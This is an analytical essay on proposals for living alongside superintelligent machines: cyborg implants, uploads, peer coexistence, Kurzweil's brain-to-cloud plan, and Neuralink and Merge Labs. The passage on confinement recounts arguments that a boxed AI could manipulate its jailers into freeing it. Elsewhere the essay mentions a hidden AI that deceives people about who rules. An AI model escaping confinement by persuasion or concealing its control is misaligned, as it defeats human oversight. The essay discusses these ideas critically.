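# Cyborgs, virtual worlds and coexistence: proposals for human life alongside superintelligent machines

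## The three arrangements and what is meant by human agency

A superintelligence is a machine intellect that greatly exceeds the best humans in nearly every field. As of late 2026, nobody has established that one exists. Writers have spent decades proposing ways for people to live with one, and most of the proposals fall into three families. In the first, people join their bodies and brains to machines. In the second, they move into computer-generated worlds or become software themselves. In the third, they keep the bodies they have and share the physical world with far cleverer machines on roughly equal terms. All of the proposals are speculative, and they come from engineers, philosophers and novelists.

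Many of the proposals assume a singularity, the supposed point after which machines improve themselves so fast that human affairs change beyond prediction. The philosopher David Chalmers, in *The Singularity*, describes the mechanism as a chain in which each generation of intelligent systems creates a more intelligent one, until the latest far exceeds any human. Eden (2016), in *The Singularity Controversy*, compared the rival accounts and found that all the careful ones include superintelligence, acceleration and a sharp break in history, but that they differ on whether machines or technologically improved people become superintelligent. The machine version usually reads as a threat and the human version as a triumph, and Eden blames much confused debate on mixing them up.

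### A day in each arrangement

The following days are invented, and nothing in them is a forecast.

A cyborg is a living person with machine parts joined to the body or brain. One example would be a bridge engineer whose parts include a brain-computer interface, a device that reads signals from the brain, writes signals into it, or both. She wakes up knowing the night's readings from four hundred sensors on the bridge she looks after. At work she follows an exchange between two machines that would take an unaided colleague a month to read. After lunch the company that maintains her implant installs an update. By evening she likes a design she rejected on Monday, and she can't tell whether she changed her own mind or the update changed it.

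Her brother spends the same day in a virtual world, a computer-generated environment that people with bodies can enter and software can inhabit. He is climbing a mountain with their father, who died some years ago and now lives as an upload, meaning his mind runs as a brain emulation. This is software that reproduces the working of a particular brain closely enough to behave as that brain would. People disagree about whether the upload is the same person as the man who died. Neither the brother nor the father knows who owns the computers. Machines feed, wash and exercise the brother's body while he is away, an idea from the physicist Max Tegmark's 2017 book *Life 3.0*, where one zone of a machine-run Earth offers this service.

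Their neighbour has no implant and doesn't want one. She sits on the town council, which is considering a machine's plan for the reservoir. The plan is probably the best anyone could devise, but the council votes it down because it would drown an orchard, and the machine leaves the orchard alone. In a peer relation, neither side can override the other at will, even if one is far more capable. The town and the machine have that relation if the machine has to accept the vote, but not if it merely chose to humour the council this time, and nobody in the room could tell which was the case.

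### Where the ideas come from

Manfred Clynes, who designed instruments at Rockland State Hospital in New York, and his colleague Nathan Kline, a psychiatrist, coined the word "cyborg" in 1960 from "cybernetic" and "organism". They proposed using drugs and regulating devices to adjust an astronaut's body to an alien environment without the astronaut having to think about it. A heart pacemaker, which senses the heart's voltage and responds with an electrical pulse, fits this idea, so in a loose sense many ordinary people are already cyborgs. Clynes and Kline wanted to help astronauts survive, whereas the proposals that concern superintelligence would use devices in the body to make people more intelligent.

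Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, described the best-known scene of uploading in *Mind Children* (1988). A robot surgeon opens the skull of a patient who is awake, measures a thin layer of brain and writes a program that imitates it. The patient can switch between the tissue and the program until satisfied that they feel alike. The surgeon then removes the tissue and starts on the next layer. By the end, the skull is empty and the patient runs on a computer.

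Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, described both human and machine routes to superhuman intelligence in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), a paper for a symposium that NASA's Lewis Research Center co-sponsored. Computers might "wake up", as might large networks together with their users. Interfaces might become so intimate that their users count as superhuman, or biologists might improve the brain directly. Vinge said he would be surprised if any of this happened before 2005 or after 2030.

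Vinge also thought that a superintelligent machine would no more be humanity's tool than people are the tools of rabbits, which is a difficulty for any plan to share the world with such machines. The best he could offer was a rule he remembered from the statistician I. J. Good, that you should treat your inferiors as you would like your superiors to treat you. Vinge found the rule wonderful but admitted that most of his friends didn't believe in it, because it is hard to say what the superior gains by following it.

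*AI Aftermath Scenarios* (Conn, 2017) summarises twelve futures from Tegmark's book, including the "Enslaved God", in which people confine a superintelligent machine and put it to work. Vinge thought confinement impractical. If jailers who thought a million times more slowly than you confined you to your house, he argued, then over some years of your own time you would surely come up with helpful advice that happened to set you free. He also doubted that building strict rules into the machine's mind would work, because rules tight enough to be safe would make it weaker than rivals without them, and competition would favour the rivals. Chalmers argued that a perfectly sealed machine is useless because nobody can observe it, and that if people do observe it, the machine can use whatever they learn to persuade them. These arguments assume that the machine wants to get out, which a machine with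 other aims might not. They help explain why so many authors have proposed some form of coexistence instead of control.

### Chalmers's four options

In 2010 Chalmers asked what place people would have in a world with machines of this kind, and gave four answers: "extinction, isolation, inferiority, or integration". Under isolation, people survive but have little or no contact with the machines, perhaps because one or both groups live in a virtual world. He thought many would find this unattractive, as a cultural and technological isolationism that ignores progress elsewhere. Under inferiority, people share a world with the machines but are inferior to them. He suspected this might not even work, because the machines would run so much faster, and he thought it could deprive human lives of significance. Machines that valued human happiness above everything would make it more bearable, but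 he still much preferred a world in which people are the machines' peers.

He proposed to get there through integration, in which people become superintelligent themselves, either through brain enhancement or through emulation followed by enhancement. He added that they would probably have to give up the biological brain entirely to keep pace in the long run.

The three families do not fit this list neatly. The cyborg family aims at integration, but an implant that leaves its owner far slower than the machines only improves her position within inferiority. Life in virtual worlds can be either isolation or integration. The brother on his mountain lives in isolation, or close to it. So does his father, unless someone speeds up and extends the father's emulation until he can keep up with the machines outside, in which case he has integrated.

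The neighbour on the council is the hard case. She shares a world with machines that outthink her, which makes her an inferior on Chalmers's list, and the only way he gives for her to become a peer is to stop being an ordinary human. People who propose coexistence as equals have to deny that being less intelligent makes her an inferior. Medical consent gives them some support, since a surgeon knows far more than the patient and still may not operate without it. But courts, hospitals and other surgeons protect the patient, and the surgeon can't outwit all of them at once.

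### Five questions about agency

All the arrangements promise comfort and most promise long life, but they differ much more in what they leave people able to decide and do. Human agency is people's capacity to form their own aims and act on them effectively, alone and together. Philosophers and social scientists have studied several parts of it separately, and each part suggests a question to ask about the arrangements.

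Human agency can mean the options a person has. The economist and philosopher Amartya Sen compared someone who is fasting with someone who is starving. They may eat equally little, but only the person fasting could choose to eat. Sen used the term "capability" for what a person is really able to do and be, whatever they end up doing. By this measure, virtual worlds look excellent from the inside. The brother can climb any mountain that anyone can describe, but he may be able to do much less about the building where his body lies.

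One question about agency is whether a person's choices are her own or have been engineered by someone else. Harry Frankfurt argued in 1971 that a desire fully belongs to a person when she wants to be moved by it. An addict who hates his craving is controlled by it in a way that a contented addict is not. But a device that could rewrite the bridge engineer's likings could also rewrite her approval of them, and she would still pass Frankfurt's test. John Christman (1991) asked instead whether she would have resisted the desire if she had watched it form. This is a better test for implants, but it is much harder to apply because the update may have changed the person who has to answer.

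One question about human agency is whether a person's acts change anything that matters. In 1974, Robert Nozick imagined a machine that could give anyone any experience, and observed that people want to do certain things, not just to experience doing them. This thought experiment counts against some virtual lives but not others. If the father's upload is conscious, his son's company makes a real difference to a real mind, whatever the mountain is made of. Even in the physical world, a person's acts can change very little, as when a human researcher finds a cure an hour before the machines would have found it.

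One part of human agency is collective control, meaning humanity's say over the shared future, as opposed to a person's say over her own life. The political scientist Robert Dahl argued in *Democracy and Its Critics* (1989) that a people governs itself only if it has the final say over what comes up for decision. He took seriously the old alternative to democracy, rule by wise guardians, and rejected it partly because he doubted that any group has the superior knowledge it would need. That objection is much weaker against superintelligent machines. His other argument, that people grow by governing themselves, holds however much the guardians know.

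People can also lose collective control without noticing. In the "Protector God" scenario that Conn lists, an all-powerful machine intervenes only in ways that preserve people's feeling that they run their own affairs, and it hides so well that many doubt it exists. People in this scenario could have plenty of options and lead busy, useful lives while being wrong about who was in charge.

A person's agency depends partly on whether they can leave an arrangement. The economist Albert Hirschman (1970) pointed out that members of a failing organisation can leave or complain, and that the threat of leaving gives complaints much of their force. The political philosopher Susan Moller Okin (2002) warned that a formal right to leave means little to a woman whose community has left her without schooling, money or anywhere to go. An upload whose body is gone is in a comparable position, as is the engineer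 if removing her implant would take away half her working memory. The neighbour is free to move to another town but would still live alongside the machines there.

### The kind master

These questions are weak tests because a sufficiently generous machine could satisfy nearly all of them. It could supply the options, refrain from manipulation, leave some worthwhile work undone, respect the council's votes and let people withdraw. If it did, would anything still be wrong?

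Philip Pettit argues in *Republicanism* (1997) that people can be unfree even when no one interferes with them. He gives the example of a slave whose kindly master never beats him or orders him about and lets him live as he likes. If freedom meant only the absence of interference, this slave would be free, which Pettit thinks is absurd. Because the master could withdraw his permission at any time, the slave will watch his moods, flatter him a little and think twice before saying anything unwelcome. Pettit calls this condition domination, which means being subject to a power that could interfere at will, whether or not it does. Conversely, a tax law interferes with people but does not dominate them if they can contest and change it.

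Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer, who defend the older idea of freedom as non-interference, reply that Pettit has misdescribed the harm. They argue that a slave is unfree to the extent that the master is likely to interfere. In particular, the slave is not free to do certain things in combination, such as live as he likes and also insult the master. Where interference is extremely unlikely, they see little loss of freedom.

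The disagreement rarely matters in practice when the masters are human, because they quarrel, go bankrupt and die, and their heirs may be cruel. With machines it could matter a great deal. If engineers could make a machine's goodwill permanent and prove it, then on Carter and Kramer's view people living under it would be about as free as anyone could wish. Pettit would still ask who could stop the machine if it acted otherwise. In a passage quoted in the economist Robin Hanson's review, *Tegmark’s Book of Foom*, Tegmark concedes that nobody yet knows how to build a self-improving machine that is guaranteed to stay friendly, or whether it can be done. As long as that is true, even someone who sides with Carter and Kramer has reason to worry about unchecked power, because nobody can show that the chance of interference is small.

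### Which comes first

Humans might build cyborg bodies and uploads before any superintelligence exists, and perhaps reach superintelligence that way. Or a superintelligence might come first and build them for people who want them. Chalmers allowed for both, and wanted human-based minds to come first if possible, since they would at least start out with human values.

The order affects nearly every answer about agency. If people build the first powerful implants themselves, they can argue over the design, regulate the makers and refuse the product. If a superintelligence builds them, people receive a new mind from something that understands the old one far better than they do, on its terms, when they have little to bargain with. Human-built enhancement is also dangerous. One of Vinge's reviewers told him that amplifying individuals would create "a rather sinister elite", and Vinge himself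 worried that humans carry millions of years of deadly competitiveness, so a mind built from scratch might be gentler.

Vinge expected enhancing human minds to be a much easier route to superintelligence than building machine minds. He reasoned that the hardest development problems are already solved in people, and that improving a working mind should be simpler than finding out what a mind is and then building one. Tegmark argues that the machine route is easier. Evolution had to produce a brain that assembles itself, repairs itself, reproduces and runs on very little energy. Engineers face none of those constraints, so they should be able to find simpler designs. In *Life 3.0* he compares this to the aviation industry, which didn't begin with mechanical birds. If he is right, a thinking machine will come before the emulated brain, and advanced cyborgs and uploads are more likely to be built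 by a superintelligence than by humans. Hanson objects that Tegmark only "suspects" that simple and powerful designs exist, and that related systems so far have not usually had such designs.

The state of AI in late 2026 supports Tegmark's view of the route to superintelligence and Hanson's view of how progress would happen. The strongest systems are artificial neural networks that companies train on huge quantities of text and then on practice problems, and they are not copies of human brains. They write software, solve research-level mathematics and work for hours at a stretch, though people still supervise the longer projects. Nobody has emulated a human brain, and implanted brain-computer interfaces remain chiefly medical devices for small numbers of patients. Vinge counted a person with a good workstation as a modest amplification, and by that measure billions of people have been amplified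 without becoming superhuman. No small team found a compact secret recipe for AI; the gains took enormous amounts of hardware and data, and several rival companies have made them. The current lead of machines does not prove that superintelligence will arrive before powerful implants or uploads, as none of these exists yet. The distinction between machines first and uploads first may also blur. Neuroscientists already use AI to trace neurons through brain scans and to decode speech from implants, so people may create the first upload, if there ever is one, using machines that are very capable but still well short of superintelligence.

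## Kurzweil's proposal to extend the brain into computers

Ray Kurzweil, an American inventor who pioneered software for reading print and recognising speech and now works at Google, thinks people can keep pace with superintelligent machines by adding to the biological brain, whereas Chalmers thought they would probably have to give it up in the end. In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), Kurzweil proposed that tiny robots would connect the brain to computers, which would take over a growing part of a person's thinking. His *The Singularity is Nearer* (2024) keeps the plan and most of the predicted dates.

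### How the link would work

Kurzweil's plan starts with a machine matching human intelligence, which he expects by 2029. He would judge this by a strict version of the Turing test, which a program passes if judges who chat by text with it and with people can't tell which is which. In the 2030s, engineers would use superhuman AI to help them build an interface between the brain and the cloud, meaning computers in remote data centres. Because the interface depends on superhuman AI, the plan doesn't get people to superintelligence before machines.

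The interface would attach to the neocortex, the folded outer layer of the brain that is largely responsible for abstract thought. Kurzweil sees the neocortex as a hierarchy in which each level works on patterns that the level below has found, and the cloud would add further levels of simulated neurons at the top. MIT Sloan's *With nanotech, expanding the brain to the cloud* reports a talk from the 2010s in which he compared this to the growth of the neocortex about two million years ago, except that the skull wouldn't limit the new expansion. He said then that the link could more than triple the number of modules, or groups of neurons, that a brain can draw on. He now expects the machine part to have thousands of times the capacity of the biological part by the time the link exists, and millions of times by 2045.

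Kurzweil doesn't think connecting the brain to computers would feel strange. In Science Friday's *‘The Singularity Is Nearer,’ Says Futurist Ray Kurzweil* (2024), a radio interview, he said that people already think with their phones, but slowly, because they have to type, and that with a direct link the answers would appear in their minds.

Nanobots would connect the brain to computers. In the 2005 account, these are robots the size of blood cells that travel in the bloodstream, where they destroy pathogens and repair DNA as well as working in the brain. Capillaries run close to nearly every neuron, so the nanobots could reach the neurons without anyone opening the skull. Their design is not settled. Noema's *In The 2030s, Nanobots In Our Brains Will Make Us ‘Godlike’* describes nanobots made from strands of DNA, while PC Gamer's *Google's AI visionary says we'll expand intelligence a millionfold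 by 2045* quotes Kurzweil as saying they will be the size of molecules. A blood cell is thousands of times wider than a small molecule, and a robot of molecular size would have no room for a processor or a radio.

### How the dates have moved

Since 1999 Kurzweil has predicted human-level AI for 2029, and since 2005 he has predicted the Singularity for 2045. He derives both dates from what he calls the law of accelerating returns, which holds that information technologies get exponentially cheaper because each advance helps engineers make the next. His main evidence is a chart of how much computation a dollar buys, which has risen steeply since 1939 through several different kinds of hardware.

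Computing power per dollar has grown more slowly than Kurzweil once said. In 2005 he put its doubling time at about a year. In 2024 he put it at about sixteen months, and reported that a dollar bought some 11,200 times as much computing power as in 2005. Doubling every year for eighteen years would have given a factor of about 262,000. The growth is still enormous, and his forecast for AI has held up well. He cites a 2018 survey in which experts expected human-level AI around 2060, but by May 2022 the forecast on the site Metaculus had moved to 2029, the year Kurzweil predicted.

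Kurzweil's nanotechnology forecast has held up less well. In 2005 he expected the technology to mature in the 2020s, but his 2024 book has it still maturing in the 2030s. Nautilus' *Ray Kurzweil Still Lives in Utopia* complains that he treats progress as a straight line when the history of technology is full of dead ends. Kurzweil defends his approach by comparing technology to a gas, whose overall behaviour is predictable even though the path of a single molecule is not. The comparison suits the price of computing, which averages over thousands of projects, but a safe nanobot for the brain is much more like a single molecule. Cheaper chips will help its designers, but they will still have to work out how to keep billions of foreign objects in someone's capillaries for decades.

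Kurzweil's definition of the Singularity has also changed. In 2005 he described the merger of people and machines as a precursor to the Singularity, which would come when progress became too fast for unenhanced minds to follow. In 2024 he uses the word for the merger. He also said in 2005 that the machine intelligence created in 2045 would be a billion times as powerful as all human intelligence. In the 2024 book, people extend their minds "many millions-fold", which looks like a smaller claim even if everyone on Earth did so. The New Republic's *The Prophet* calls his Singularity "somewhat hard to pin down by design", and whether or not he intended it, a changeable definition makes the predicted date easier to keep.

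### Subsense

In September 2026 Subsense, a four-year-old company in Palo Alto, announced that Kurzweil was joining it as an adviser on products and vision. *AI visionary Ray Kurzweil is joining a Silicon Valley startup* (Oreskovic, 2026) reports that Subsense's customers would inhale charged nanoparticles, much like an allergy spray, and wear a cap containing magnetic coils. The cap would control the particles to stimulate neurons or read their activity. Unlike the implants of Subsense's better-known rival Neuralink, this would not require surgery.

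The cap Subsense showed at the announcement was a non-working mock-up. The company is doing preclinical research, including some experiments on mice, and hopes to offer a medical product before a consumer one. It has raised $27 million. Pulse 2.0's *Subsense Expands Funding To $27 Million To Advance Non-Surgical Brain-Computer Interface Development* lists early results the company claims in materials, neural signal reading and in vitro stimulation (outside a living body).

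Even if Subsense succeeded completely, it would still be far from Kurzweil's plan. A medical device can be useful if it shifts the activity of a large group of neurons in roughly the right direction. A device that added levels to the neocortex would have to exchange detailed signals with enormous numbers of individual neurons, fast enough to support thought, and would need remote software that could interpret those signals. MIT Media Lab's *Merging Brain and AI at the Nanoscale* describes devices closer to Kurzweil's idea, "synthetic electronic neurons" that would add computing power to the brain's own networks, but presents them as a longer-term prospect.

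### Whether the outside part belongs to the person

If all this worked, the bridge engineer with the implant would do some of her thinking in a data centre. If the machine part were an assistant, she would do less and less of her own work as it grew, but if it were part of her, she would be getting cleverer. Kurzweil takes the second view and says that AI will extend people rather than compete with them.

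The best-known argument on his side comes from *The extended mind* (1998), by the philosopher Andy Clark and the Chalmers of the four options. It begins with the computer game Tetris, in which players fit falling shapes into gaps. Rotating a shape in your head takes about a second, while choosing and pressing a button that rotates it on the screen takes about three-tenths of a second. A future player might have an implant that rotates shapes as fast as the button does, and most people would be happy to call the implant's work thinking. The button does the same job and differs only in being outside the skull. To say that this difference settles the matter is to assume that thinking can only happen inside the skull, which is the point in dispute.

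Clark and Chalmers then extend the argument from processing to beliefs. Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease, writes whatever he learns in a notebook that he carries everywhere. When he wants to visit the Museum of Modern Art, he looks up the address and walks to 53rd Street. Inga remembers the address and walks there too. She believed the museum was on 53rd Street before she recalled the address, and Clark and Chalmers argue that Otto believed it before he opened the notebook. They count the notebook as part of his mind because he consults it constantly, can get at it easily and trusts its entries without checking. They suggest a fourth condition, that he consciously endorsed each entry at some point, but aren't sure it is necessary.

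You might object that Otto can lose his notebook. Clark and Chalmers reply that people also lose the use of their brains when asleep or drunk, and that a link only has to be reliable. The engineer's link could be reliable enough if the network stays up and she keeps paying for the service.

The main objection is that something can be connected to a thinking process without being part of it. The philosophers Frederick Adams and Kenneth Aizawa joked that, on Clark's view, a pencil could think that two and two make four because it was coupled to a mathematician. They also argued that marks in a notebook have meaning only because people agree on it, whereas brain states have meaning of their own. Brie Gertler, another critic, finds the claim about beliefs more contentious than the claim about processing.

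This objection is stronger against the notebook than against Kurzweil's extra neocortex. If simulated neurons did what real ones do, it would be hard to deny that they were thinking. But they could think without being part of her, just as an employee in constant touch with his boss thinks without being part of the boss. Clark and Chalmers would not be much troubled by this, because they allow that other people can hold some of your beliefs for you, such as a waiter who knows your favourite dishes. But the waiter works for the restaurant, so something can be part of your mind in their sense and still answer to somebody else.

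Clark and Chalmers's condition about trust makes this worse. Otto acts on whatever he reads in his notebook, so anyone who can alter it can send him to 51st Street. Clark and Chalmers ask whether he would believe a tampered entry, but leave the question open. They suggest that interfering with a person's surroundings may sometimes be as serious as interfering with the person. Courts that took this view would treat a company that altered the engineer's machine part without asking like a surgeon who operated without consent.

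### The shrinking biological share

A simple calculation illustrates how quickly the machine part of the engineer's mind could overtake the biological part. It assumes that the machine part starts with 1% of the computation of her biological brain and doubles every year, while the biological part stays the same. The 1% is invented, and the doubling rate is the one Kurzweil gave in 2005. After *t* years the machine part does 0.01 × 2^*t* times as much computation as the biological part, so the biological share of the total is 1 / (1 + 0.01 × 2^*t*). The last column uses his newer doubling time.

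| Years after the link | Biological share if the machine part doubles yearly | Biological share if it doubles every 16 months |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99% | 99% |
| 7 | 44% | 72% |
| 10 | 9% | 36% |
| 20 | 0.01% | 0.3% |

If the machine part doubles every year, she is still about 93% biological after three years and might conclude that the worriers had exaggerated. After ten years she is 9% biological. The starting figure hardly matters, because a machine part that began a hundred times smaller would take less than seven extra years to overtake her brain.

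The part of a mind that does most of the computation need not make most of the decisions. Kurzweil points out that the cerebellum, which handles practised movements, has more neurons than the neocortex, although the neocortex does more of the higher thinking. Having more neurons does not put the cerebellum in charge of the person. Similarly, the engineer's neurons could in principle direct a machine part ten thousand times their size, if the two were connected in the right way.

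### Who decides

One way to connect the biological and machine parts of an engineer's extended brain would be to give the biological part a veto, so that the machine part's proposals take effect only after her neurons approve them. This would slow her down badly. Kurzweil puts the brain's speed at several hundred cycles per second and that of electronics at several billion, which is roughly ten million times faster. One second of her attention would therefore be like a wait of nearly four months for the machine part. The real gap might be much smaller, since a cycle is not equivalent to a thought, but an engineer who gave up her veto would still have a large advantage over one who kept it. Vinge similarly argued that machines bound by strict rules would be at a disadvantage to machines without them.

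She could save time by voting only on important matters, but the machine part would then decide which matters were important and write the summaries she used to judge them. Even within her own mind, she would not meet Dahl's condition for self-government, which is a final say over what comes up for decision.

If she has no veto, most of the deciding happens in the machine part. Clark and Chalmers's argument offers her some comfort, because if the machine part belongs to her, she is still the one deciding, just as she is the one who catches a ball when her cerebellum guides her hand. I think the comparison works only up to a point, because other people can update the machine part but not her cerebellum.

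In 2005 Kurzweil cited as a sign of progress that patients could already download new software to their neural implants from outside the body. This spares them an operation, but the same channel could let someone else change how the implant works. The engineer might own the hardware in her head and rent everything beyond it from a company that could raise its prices, go bankrupt or sell itself to a competitor. Something like this has already happened, though with far less at stake than if someone rented nine-tenths of her thinking. Second Sight, a Californian company, made retinal implants that gave blind people a crude form of sight. When it ran into financial trouble, it stopped supporting the implants, and its patients were left with obsolete electronics in their eyes.

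In Pettit's terms, the company dominates her even if it never misuses its position. This could be true when the machine part is only 1% of the total, if that 1% affects what she remembers or notices. If she owned the computers and could refuse any update, she might not be dominated even when the machine part is 99.99%. Control over updates therefore matters more than the biological share, but it would be hard for her to exercise because she would have to rely partly on the existing machine part to check the code that would replace it.

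When Science Friday's interviewer asked about losing control of AI, Kurzweil pointed to industry guidelines and to the fear of lawsuits, which gives companies a strong motive to avoid harm. Lawsuits work when victims know that something has gone wrong, as they would if an implant caused seizures. But an implant that made its owner slightly fonder of the maker's products might never produce a complaint. In *Human Body Version 2.0*, Kurzweil also offers the reassurance that the machine part will still belong to a human-machine civilisation because it derives from human intelligence, but the same would be true of an AI that overruled everybody.

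### Many small steps

Kurzweil's best reply is that nobody will have to accept all this at once. He wrote that people will reach the Singularity through "a great many small steps, each seemingly benign and modest in scope". In his view, each new device will have to meet a human need, and people will discard many that don't. In 2024 he compared people who now say they would never connect their brains to the cloud to those who once couldn't imagine carrying a phone everywhere.

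This is a good answer to the worry that a machine will seize people's minds by force. It also lets people stop partway. If the third update makes the engineer miserable, she can refuse the fourth, and other customers can learn from her experience.

It is a weaker answer to the question of who decides because, as with Frankfurt's test, an update can change the judge along with what she is judging. In the example, the mind that approves the first step is 99% biological, but the mind that approves the step after year ten is 91% machine. Kurzweil's promise that the link will "feel the same" doesn't help, since it would also feel the same if someone had tampered with it. She might also approve every step and reach a result she would have rejected at the start. Whether she would still be the same woman is another question, which also arises in thought experiments where surgeons replace a brain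 piece by piece.

Refusing also gets harder with time. Kurzweil expects prices to fall so fast that new technology reaches the poor only a few years after the rich, and he thinks this answers the fear of a permanent elite. But if the machine part of a person's mind doubles in size every year, someone five years ahead has a machine part 32 times as large as someone five years behind. His comparison with phones also applies here, since many people carry one partly because employers, banks and friends now assume they do.

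His 2024 figures create another difficulty. If the machine part already has thousands of times the brain's capacity when the link first opens, and users can draw on all of it, the biological share falls below 0.1% on the first day. Connecting would be a single large step, and the small steps would all have come earlier, with phones and headsets that people could put down.

The engineer could protect herself by disconnecting every few months and reviewing, with her biological brain alone, how she had changed. This would come close to Christman's test of whether she would have resisted the change. But Clark and Chalmers observe that a brain that learns alongside outside tools develops to fit them. After ten years with the link, her unaided brain might be a poor judge of the life she had led, and might want above all to reconnect.

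## Neuralink, Merge Labs and the attempt to keep up with AI through brain interfaces

Nobody can build Kurzweil's nanobots yet, but engineers have connected human brains to computers by cruder means for more than twenty years. Two companies in this field have founders who hope the technology will stop people falling behind machines. Elon Musk founded Neuralink in 2016, and it has since put implants in the brains of a few dozen people, most of them paralysed. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, co-founded Merge Labs, which launched publicly in January 2026 with $252 million in funding but no product.

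### Musk's argument and Altman's

Musk has said for years that anyone with a phone is already a cyborg in a sense, but that the connection between person and machine is the weak point. People can take in a picture at a glance, but can send information only as fast as they talk or type. In a 2024 interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman, he estimated that a person's output averages less than one bit per second over a day. A bit is the information in the answer to one yes-or-no question. He suggested that talking to a human would be like talking to a tree for a fast machine. If the link carried far more information, people could tell machines what they want quickly and precisely enough to keep steering them.

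Musk also has an idea about why a more intelligent machine would accept human direction. He divides the brain into the limbic system, which handles emotions and drives, and the cortex, which plans. The cortex is much more intelligent, yet it spends a great deal of its effort satisfying the limbic system's drives, and a digital third layer might serve the cortex in the same way. Neuroscientists would object that the brain doesn't divide so neatly. A bigger problem is that the cortex evolved together with the limbic system and can't outlive the body they share, whereas an AI in a data centre can outlive its user.

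In his 2017 essay *The Merge*, Altman worried more about conflict than speed. He argued that two species that both want to be dominant will fight, so he would rather have humans and AI on a single team whose members care about each other. He called a merge "probably our best-case scenario" and defined it loosely enough to include both electrodes in the brain and a close friendship with a chatbot. He also thought it had already begun, because phones direct what people do and social media feeds determine how they feel. His own experience weakens the case for merging, since he admitted that he found the algorithms very hard to resist and had become addicted to the internet, which sounds more like being controlled by a machine than cooperating with it.

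Altman's argument has another gap. Even if some people are connected to machines, other machines would still have no human attached, and these could compete with everybody else. People with good interfaces might also compete with people without them.

Hyperdimensional's *Humanity's Next Leap* makes a similar case about humanity as a whole. It doubts that people can keep collective control of the world unless they merge with machines faster. But a better brain interface would make each person more capable without helping people agree. Collective control also depends on parliaments, courts and treaties, which are slow for reasons that have little to do with how quickly people can enter information into computers.

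### From a firing neuron to a moving cursor

Neuralink's first patient was Noland Arbaugh, an Arizonan paralysed from the neck down in a swimming accident. Vance describes the January 2024 operation in *The Merge*, a magazine profile that shares its title with Altman's essay. A surgeon removed a circle of skull, and a robot sewed very fine threads with a total of 1,024 electrodes into the motor cortex, the part of the brain that directs voluntary movement. The threads hang from an implant about the size of a coin, which fills the hole in the skull.

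Arbaugh can't move his hand, but when he tries to, neurons in his motor cortex still fire. Each firing changes the voltage around the neuron for about a thousandth of a second, and an electrode close enough detects the change. The implant amplifies these tiny signals, separates them from the background noise, counts them over short intervals and sends the counts to a computer by radio.

The computer must then learn what the counts mean. During calibration, the user watches a dot move around a screen and tries to move a hand along with it, while software looks for the relation between the firing and the movement. In a simple version, the cursor's horizontal speed is a weighted sum of the firing rates:

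speed = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + w₃r₃ + …

Here each *r* is the firing rate at one electrode and each *w* is a weight the software has learned. A neuron might fire forty times a second when the user tries to move right and ten times when he tries to move left, so its electrode gets a positive weight. One neuron is too erratic to rely on, but a hundred together give a fairly steady estimate. A second sum gives the vertical speed. The software also learns to treat some other attempted movement, such as pressing a finger down, as a click.

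Users see the cursor drift, correct it, and gradually improve, as they would with an unfamiliar mouse. According to Tesla Mag's *Neuralink* (2026), users start by trying to move their hand, but within minutes they stop thinking about the hand and the cursor goes where they want.

An implant like this detects attempted movements from activity in one small region of the brain. It can't read a user's opinions or work out why he wants to click on something. Some research groups have put electrodes in areas that control speech and decoded the words people were trying to say, but this still relies mainly on the brain's instructions to the mouth and throat.

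### Molecules and ultrasound

Merge Labs wants to reach many more neurons without putting an implant into brain tissue. Core Memory's *OpenAI and Sam Altman Back A Bold New Take On Fusing Humans* gives the fullest account of the plan, though its author had introduced Altman to one of the scientific founders. The company would first get specially designed proteins into the neurons, presumably through a gene therapy that makes the cells produce them. When a neuron was active, its proteins would change how it responded to ultrasound. A device would send ultrasound into the brain and pick up the echoes, and software would use the echoes to work out what the neurons were doing.

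The electrodes on current implants go a few millimetres deep and detect only the neurons near them. Ultrasound can travel many centimetres, and a Merge founder says it can still distinguish details a tenth of a millimetre across. A cube of cortex that size contains dozens of neurons, so Merge would record the activity of small groups of neurons throughout the brain, whereas Neuralink records individual neurons in one area.

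Other companies use ultrasound without the proteins, to measure blood flow. Active neurons draw in more blood, and sound waves scatter off the moving red cells. Aleph's *Ultrasound imaging of the brain* (2026) presents a detailed image of the blood vessels in a living person's brain, made through the intact skull. Such an image is still a long way from a record of thoughts. Blood also responds a second or more after the neurons do, which makes it a poor signal for steering a cursor. Merge's proteins could avoid this delay if they responded to the neuron itself.

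Most of what Merge needs doesn't exist in a usable form. According to Core Memory, no current gene therapy spreads widely enough through the brain, and making enough for one adult would cost hundreds of thousands of dollars or more. The first device might sit on the dura, the membrane around the brain, so a surgeon would probably still have to open the skull. Observer's *Sam Altman’s Latest Startup Takes On Elon Musk’s Neuralink* (2026) quotes the company as thinking "in decades rather than years".

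This timescale fits badly with the founders' motives. Alex Blania, another co-founder, told Core Memory that while thinking about how soon human-level AI might arrive, he came to see such a device as equally important. If human-level AI is close and the device is decades away, people would have to get through the most dangerous years without the device. AI might speed up the research, as OpenAI hopes, but people would then be relying on AI to help design the device meant to let them keep up with it.

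### What the implants have done so far

Only about a hundred people have received an implanted brain-computer interface in a clinical trial, according to Infobae's *Exingeniero de Neuralink lanzó startup que compite con empresas de chips cerebrales* (2026). Neuralink had 21 participants in January 2026 and claimed more than thirty by November. On 25 November it announced that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had allowed it to start a pivotal trial, the kind companies use to seek approval for sale. The trial is for people with ALS, a disease that gradually destroys the nerve cells controlling the muscles. It will assess long-term safety and how well patients control devices in daily life, Engadget's *Neuralink receives FDA approval for 'pivotal' brain implant trial in ALS patients* (2026) reports. Silverman's *Elon Musk’s Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain*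 (2026) stresses that the FDA has approved a trial and not the implant.

People with Neuralink implants use them to move cursors, play games and operate robotic arms, and a participant named Nick has fed himself with a robotic arm. Some have typed up to 40 words a minute by imagining finger movements that correspond to letters. Neuralink says that no implant has caused a serious adverse event, but nearly all this information comes from the company, which chooses what to publish.

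The best-known failure came in the weeks after Arbaugh's operation, when some of the threads pulled out of his brain tissue and he lost much of his control over the cursor until engineers rewrote the software. Popular Science's *39% of electrodes work after second ‘successful’ human Neuralink implant* shows that many of the second patient's electrodes didn't work either. Neuralink has since changed its methods and says that the signal was better in 18 of the next 20 participants.

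The company has also grown more slowly than Musk predicted. Becker's Hospital Review's *Elon Musk* reports his statement on December 31, 2025, that high-volume production and almost entirely automated surgery would begin in 2026. The number of participants rose from 21 to thirty-odd in ten months, which is a respectable pace for a medical trial but not high volume.

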